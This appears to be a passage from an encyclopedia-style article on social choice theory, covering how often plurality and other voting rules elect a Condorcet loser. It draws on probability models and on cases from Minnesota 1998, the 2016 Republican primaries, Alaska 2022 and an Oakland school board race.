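With four candidates, Bruns and colleagues find slightly lower rates under the equal-division model. When a Condorcet loser exists, plurality elects it 2.27% of the time and anti-plurality 2.38% of the time. A Condorcet loser also exists less often, in 84% of elections, so plurality's overall rate falls from 2.8% with three candidates to 1.9% with four. The strict paradox occurs in 0.16% of the elections in which majorities rank all the candidates without a cycle, compared with 1.1% for three candidates.

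Minimax, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule can elect a Condorcet loser only when there is no Condorcet winner. Under the equal-division model, about 7.9% of large four-candidate elections have a Condorcet loser and no Condorcet winner. But Brandt and colleagues calculate that minimax elects the loser in only 0.06% of all elections, which is less than 1% of the elections in which it could happen. Plurality elects the Condorcet loser about thirty times as often as minimax does.

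Failures are more common in small electorates, partly because ties occur often. With three voters and four candidates, minimax's failure rate reaches 2.2%, and the rate for Young's rule peaks at about 0.9%. The rate for Dodgson's rule never exceeds about 0.01% in the simulations, which is consistent with its failures requiring a stronger cycle. Adding candidates does not make failures more common, and with more than ten candidates, all three rules fail in fewer than 0.005% of simulated elections.

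Brandt and colleagues also simulate less artificial electorates. With four candidates and 50 or 51 voters, minimax fails most often under the independent model, in up to about 0.25% of elections, and least often under a spatial model, where voters and candidates are random points on a plane and each voter prefers nearer candidates. Dodgson's rule never elects a Condorcet loser in the spatial model.

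Plassmann and Tideman also used a spatial model, which they fitted to real ballots. Their simulations had only three candidates, so none of the Condorcet-consistent rules they tested could elect a Condorcet loser.

### Left–right voters and polarising candidates

Real voters often see candidates as lying on a line from left to right. With three candidates, single-peaked preferences on such a line mean that nobody ranks the middle candidate last, which rules out two of the six rankings. Kamwa and Valognes (2017), in *Scoring Rules and Preference Restrictions*, examine this pattern and two others, assuming that all divisions among the remaining rankings are equally likely. In large electorates, the probabilities of electing a Condorcet loser are:

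| Voters' rankings | Plurality | Borda | Anti-plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.8% | 0 | 3.0% |
| One candidate never last | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| One candidate never in the middle | 11.1% | 0 | 4.9% |
| One candidate never first | 0 | 0 | 4.9% |

Plurality's failure rate stays at 1/36 when preferences follow a left–right line. The middle candidate can still lose first places to both sides, leaving a candidate at one end with the most votes. But scoring rules from Borda to anti-plurality never elect a Condorcet loser in this setting. Suppose a Condorcet loser L is at one end and M is in the middle. Everyone who does not rank L first prefers M to L, and these voters are a majority because L is a Condorcet loser. Each of L's supporters gives L a lead of 1 − s points over M. When s is at least 1/2, each of the other voters gives M a lead of at least 1 − s, so M finishes ahead of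 L.

Under the second restriction, every voter ranks one polarising candidate either first or last. Plurality's failure rate is then 1/9, four times its rate without the restriction. Whenever plurality fails, it elects the polarising candidate, who is last on more than half the ballots and so a majority loser. Plurality can therefore fail more often than it does under the standard models.

Under the third restriction, one of the three candidates is nobody's favourite. Plurality cannot elect that candidate, and since only the other two receive votes, its count is a head-to-head contest between them. Anti-plurality may elect the candidate nobody ranks first, because few voters rank that candidate last.

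Under both standard models and all three restrictions, moving a scoring rule closer to Borda from either side never makes failure more likely. Whether plurality or anti-plurality is more likely to fail, however, depends on the assumptions about voters. The two are equally likely to fail with independent voters, anti-plurality is slightly more likely to fail when all divisions are equally likely, and plurality is clearly more likely to fail when voters rank candidates along a left–right line.

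### Approval and Bucklin voting

Approval voting's rank also depends on the model. Kamwa (2019), in *The Condorcet Efficiency of the Preference Approval Voting*, reports that with three candidates and independent voters who have strict rankings, approval voting elects Condorcet losers exactly as often as plurality and anti-plurality do, regardless of how many voters approve one candidate and how many approve two. With more than three candidates, approval voting fails more often than plurality. But Gehrlein and co-authors (2016), whom Kamwa also cites, found that with three candidates and models like the equal-division one, approval voting was less likely to elect the Condorcet loser than either plurality or anti-plurality.

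In Kamwa's formulas, the failure also becomes less likely as more voters are indifferent between two of the three candidates, because approval totals then follow head-to-head results more closely. If every voter is indifferent between two candidates, the totals and the head-to-head results agree completely and the failure disappears.

With three candidates and many independent voters, Bucklin voting fails as often as anti-plurality. Each candidate gets about a third of the first places, so nobody has a majority and second places are added. Each candidate's total is then about two thirds of the voters, and the candidate with the fewest last places wins, as under anti-plurality.

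Estimating how often score voting and majority judgment fail requires an assumption about how voters use the scale, as well as a model of random rankings, because voters with the same ranking can give the candidates different scores or grades.

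## Evidence from real elections

Models can estimate how often plurality elects a Condorcet loser, but it is hard to show that it did so in a particular election. Plurality returns do not record how the losing candidates' supporters would have divided between the winner and each rival.

Polls could show how voters would choose between each pair of candidates, but pollsters rarely ask. *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2016) found only four published polls from the whole 2016 US presidential campaign that tested head-to-head contests beyond the two leading candidates. Critics have called many older examples of voting paradoxes anecdotal because scholars had to guess voters' preferences.

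Ranked ballots are much better evidence, and researchers now have them from about 2,000 political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. But those elections did not use plurality, so the ballots show only who would have won under plurality if people had voted the same way.

### Minnesota, 1998

Jesse Ventura, a former professional wrestler, won the 1998 election for governor of Minnesota with 37% of the vote. The Republican, Norm Coleman, had 35% and the Democrat, Skip Humphrey, had 28%. *Back into the Ring* turns the result into a profile of 100 voters:

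- 35 voters: Coleman > Humphrey > Ventura
- 28 voters: Humphrey > Coleman > Ventura
- 20 voters: Ventura > Coleman > Humphrey
- 17 voters: Ventura > Humphrey > Coleman

On these rankings, Ventura loses 37–63 to each rival and is a majority loser, while Coleman is the Condorcet winner. But only the first choices come from the election. The textbook presents the rest of the rankings as speculation, and a footnote refers to a "well-researched opposing view".

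Given the first choices, Ventura was a Condorcet loser if at least 16 of Humphrey's 28 voters preferred Coleman to Ventura and at least 23 of Coleman's 35 voters preferred Humphrey to Ventura. To be a majority loser, Ventura must have been the last choice of at least 51 of the 63 who voted for someone else.

These conditions are demanding because they require most supporters of each major party to prefer the other major party's candidate to an outsider. If voters instead saw Ventura as standing between the parties, he could have been the Condorcet winner. That would have required only 14 of Humphrey's 28 voters and 14 of Coleman's 35 to have him as their second choice. The returns are equally consistent with both possibilities.

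### New York, 1970

The claim that a winner was a Condorcet loser is more plausible when the losing candidates resemble each other. In 1970, James Buckley won a US Senate seat in New York against two more liberal opponents, Charles Goodell and Richard Ottinger, who together took 60% of the vote. *Preventing Social Disappointment in Elections* (2018) treats Buckley as a Condorcet loser on the assumption that voters had single-peaked preferences and that Goodell and Ottinger split the liberal vote.

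With Buckley at one end of a left–right line, that assumption implies only that he would have lost to the liberal in the middle, because supporters of the liberal at the other end must have ranked him last. Supporters of the middle candidate could have ranked either of the others second and still had single-peaked preferences. Buckley was therefore a Condorcet loser only if enough of them preferred the other liberal to him. That is likely if ideology decided their second choices, but it doesn't follow from the vote totals.

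### The 2016 Republican primaries

For Donald Trump's nomination in 2016 there is at least some direct evidence. In early March, two national polls asked Republican voters to choose among the four remaining candidates and then between Trump and individual rivals. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports these results, in percent:

| | ABC News/Washington Post | NBC News/Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|
| **Respondents** | 400 | 397 |
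| **Trump, all four running** | 34 | 30 |
| **Cruz** | 25 | 27 |
| **Rubio** | 18 | 20 |
| **Kasich** | 13 | 22 |
| **Trump against Cruz** | 41–54 | 40–57 |
| **Trump against Rubio** | 45–51 | 43–56 |
| **Trump against Kasich** | not asked | 40–57 |

In the second poll, Trump leads the field but loses head-to-head to every rival, so a plurality vote matching this poll would elect the Condorcet loser. The first poll suggests the same result but omits one of the head-to-head contests.

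Each poll had about 400 respondents, and each leaves a different result uncertain. In the NBC poll, all three of Trump's head-to-head defeats are statistically significant, but his three-point lead over Cruz in the full field is not. A gap that small could easily arise by chance if the two were equally popular. In the ABC poll, Trump's lead and his defeat by Cruz are significant, but his defeat by Rubio is not. Neither poll alone therefore establishes that Trump was both the plurality winner and the Condorcet loser. Kurrild-Klitgaard draws the safer conclusion that at least one rival would have beaten Trump head-to-head.

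Neither poll shows that Trump was a majority loser. The 57% who preferred Cruz to Trump, the 57% who preferred Kasich and the 56% who preferred Rubio may have been partly different people, and the pollsters did not ask voters which candidate they ranked last.

A national poll from one week is also limited evidence about a nomination that depended on a series of state contests. Kurrild-Klitgaard thinks it plausible that Trump would have lost the nomination if the primaries had included runoffs. The polls support that for early March, but campaigning before a runoff could have changed voters' preferences.

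### Alaska, 2022

In August 2022 Alaska used instant-runoff voting to fill a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. The Democrat Mary Peltola faced two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, compiled the ballots from the state's data:

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
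|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Begich** | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| **Palin** | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| **Peltola** | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

In head-to-head comparisons from the ranked ballots of Alaska's August 2022 special US House election, Begich beat Peltola 87,859–79,451 and Palin 101,217–63,618, and Peltola beat Palin 91,266–86,026. Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser. Begich had the fewest first-place votes, so instant-runoff voting eliminated him first, and Peltola then beat Palin in the final round. Plurality would also have elected Peltola, who was neither the Condorcet winner nor the Condorcet loser.

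Peltola, the winner, had 40% of first choices, and two Republicans shared the other 60%. More than a quarter of Begich's supporters ranked Peltola second, and about a fifth named no second choice. Without the rankings, this election would look much like Buckley's, and anyone who assumed that Republican voters preferred both Republicans to Peltola would call her a majority loser.

Peltola beat Palin by 5,240 votes, but 11,290 voters ranked Begich first and named no second choice, which leaves some doubt about which of the two finalists more voters preferred. If at least 8,266 of those voters (73%) preferred Palin, she would have beaten Peltola on full preferences. Instant-runoff voting would then have elected the Condorcet loser, Peltola, because of exhausted ballots, unless about 70% of the voters who marked only Palin preferred Peltola to Begich. The voters who marked only Begich probably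 didn't favor Palin that strongly. Among Begich's supporters who named a second choice, 64% chose Palin, and if the others had split the same way, Peltola would still have won by about 2,200 votes.

Peltola's final total was 48% of all the ballots in the table. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports that a very high share of winners also lack a majority of all ballots in the final round, although ranked choice voting almost always elects the Condorcet winner on the ballots as cast.

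In *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, Clelland (2023) estimated the same election's results under two other rules. Approval voting would probably have elected Peltola, though this is far from certain, and STAR voting would almost certainly have elected Begich.

### A near miss in Oakland

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, examined 421 US ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2023. All but one had a Condorcet loser. In 228 of them, one candidate had more than half of the first-place votes, so the plurality winner could not have lost a head-to-head contest. Plurality could therefore have elected a Condorcet loser in at most 193 of the elections.

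Many Condorcet losers are too weak to win under any common rule. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, Jimmy Van Bramer lost head-to-head to both rivals by more than two to one and got 18% of first-place votes. In a 2022 race for the Alaska legislature, the Condorcet loser got under 4%. The standard models treat all candidates alike and so do not allow for such weak ones, which may lead them to exaggerate how often plurality fails. But a Condorcet loser can be a serious contender, as Palin was when she finished second with 31% of first-place votes.

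The one election without a Condorcet loser came close to a plurality failure. Three candidates ran for an Oakland school board seat in 2022, and these totals follow from the ballot counts that Fox and Bruyns print:

| | First places | Head-to-head victory |
|---|---|---|
| **Resnick** | 10,015 | beats Manigo 12,352–11,753 |
| **Hutchinson** | 8,227 | beats Resnick 12,421–12,165 |
| **Manigo** | 8,190 | beats Hutchinson 11,370–11,322 |

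The three candidates form a cycle. Resnick had the most first-place votes and would have won under plurality, while Hutchinson won the instant runoff. If 300 of the 2,337 voters who ranked Hutchinson > Resnick > Manigo had put Manigo second instead, the first-place votes would have stayed the same, but Manigo would have beaten Resnick 12,053–12,052. Resnick would then have lost to both rivals while still leading the plurality count.

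If about 1% of the 26,432 voters had reversed their last two choices, the election would have produced a strict Borda paradox. The plurality order would have been Resnick, Hutchinson, Manigo, and the majority order would have been the reverse.

### Counts from the ranked-ballot archives

Fox and Bruyns tested five variants of the Borda count but did not count plurality's failures. Three of the variants can elect a majority loser, and two of those three give extra weight to high places. One doubles the points at each step up the ballot, so three candidates get 4, 2 and 1, which puts second place at s = 1/3 on the scale from 0 to 1. Neither of these two variants elected a Condorcet loser in any of the 421 elections. This is not surprising, because the models would predict only one or two failures in that many three-candidate elections at s = 1/3.

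The third vulnerable variant gives ranked candidates their usual Borda points and unranked candidates nothing. It would have elected a majority loser in two of the 109 elections that had one, both with only two candidates. In a 2018 contest in San Leandro, California, 11,902 voters ranked Aguilar first and 11,358 ranked Thomas first. But more of Aguilar's supporters than Thomas's ranked the opponent second, which earned the opponent a point per ballot, so Thomas would have won by 30,286 points to 30,226. Fox and Bruyns report the same 1.8% failure rate for Condorcet losers, but no whole number of failures in the 420 elections with a Condorcet loser gives that rate. With two candidates, a majority loser is also the Condorcet loser, so the rate should be two in 420, or 0.5%.

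Fox and Bruyns probably undercount majority losers. They count a last place only if the ballot leaves out at most one candidate, but they calculate the majority from all ballots. They can therefore miss a candidate whom most voters dislike but leave off their ballots.

McCune and Wilson write that plurality elects Condorcet losers "at a much higher rate" than any commonly studied ranked rule, but they don't give a figure for real elections. They count a different bad result, in which instant-runoff voting elects the candidate with the most last places. To get comparable cases, they ran each election until three candidates remained. They then completed ballots that named only one of the three, based on how that candidate's other supporters ranked the remaining two.

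| Elections | Number examined | Winner has the most last places |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 325 | 19 (5.8%) |
| Scotland | 1,128 | 101 (9.0%) |
| Scotland, one candidate per party | 1,128 | 38 (3.4%) |
| United States | 401 | 11 (2.7%) |

The Scottish figure falls by more than half when each party keeps only one candidate. Most Scottish contests fill several seats, and parties often run more than one person, so the full figure is a poor guide to single-winner elections. In the other collections, between 3% and 6% of winners were ranked last more often than either of the other two finalists. Instant-runoff voting ends with a head-to-head contest, so none of these winners can be last on more than half of the completed ballots. Real electorates do sometimes choose divisive winners, but these counts do not measure how often plurality would elect a majority loser.

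The largest comparison is the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 elections, roughly half of them political. It generally finds that instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods perform best overall and are unlikely to elect "weak" or "fringe" candidates. The accompanying data site, *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, defines a winner as fringe if their average Borda score is below a chosen percentage of the highest score. A Condorcet loser may not be fringe by this definition, because they can come second on Borda points.

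Recounting ranked ballots under plurality also assumes that people would have voted for the candidate they ranked first. Fox and Bruyns acknowledge that voters might have ranked the candidates differently under a different rule. Under plurality, some would abandon a favourite who had no chance, and parties would have more reason to agree on one candidate. Both would make a divided majority less common, so a recount may show more failures than real plurality elections would produce.

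### Few opportunities for minimax

Political elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, so minimax, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule can rarely elect a Condorcet loser. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 US ranked-choice elections. Fox and Bruyns also find two exceptions in their slightly smaller collection. One is the Oakland election, which had no Condorcet loser.

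The other is a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council. Its three strongest candidates formed a cycle, and one of the two minor candidates was the Condorcet loser. Minimax can elect a Condorcet loser in this situation, but the cycle was far too weak. Yusra Arab lost to Robin Worlobah by 19 votes, 4,037 to 4,056. To beat Arab under minimax, a minor candidate would have needed to come at least that close to every rival, or Arab would have needed a worse defeat elsewhere.

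A poll from spring 2015 shows the same pattern with larger gaps. Among 355 Republican voters, Scott Walker led Jeb Bush 46–42, Bush led Ted Cruz 49–40, and Cruz led Walker 41–36. Chris Christie trailed all three by at least 25 points, while none of them trailed by more than nine. The cycle may have been an accident of the sample, since none of the leads within it is statistically significant. Even if it was real, minimax would have chosen Bush, whose only deficit was four points.

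Cycles and ties may be more common outside politics. *BallotRank* finds a Condorcet winner in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. Minimax could have elected a Condorcet loser only in the remaining 5,900 or so.
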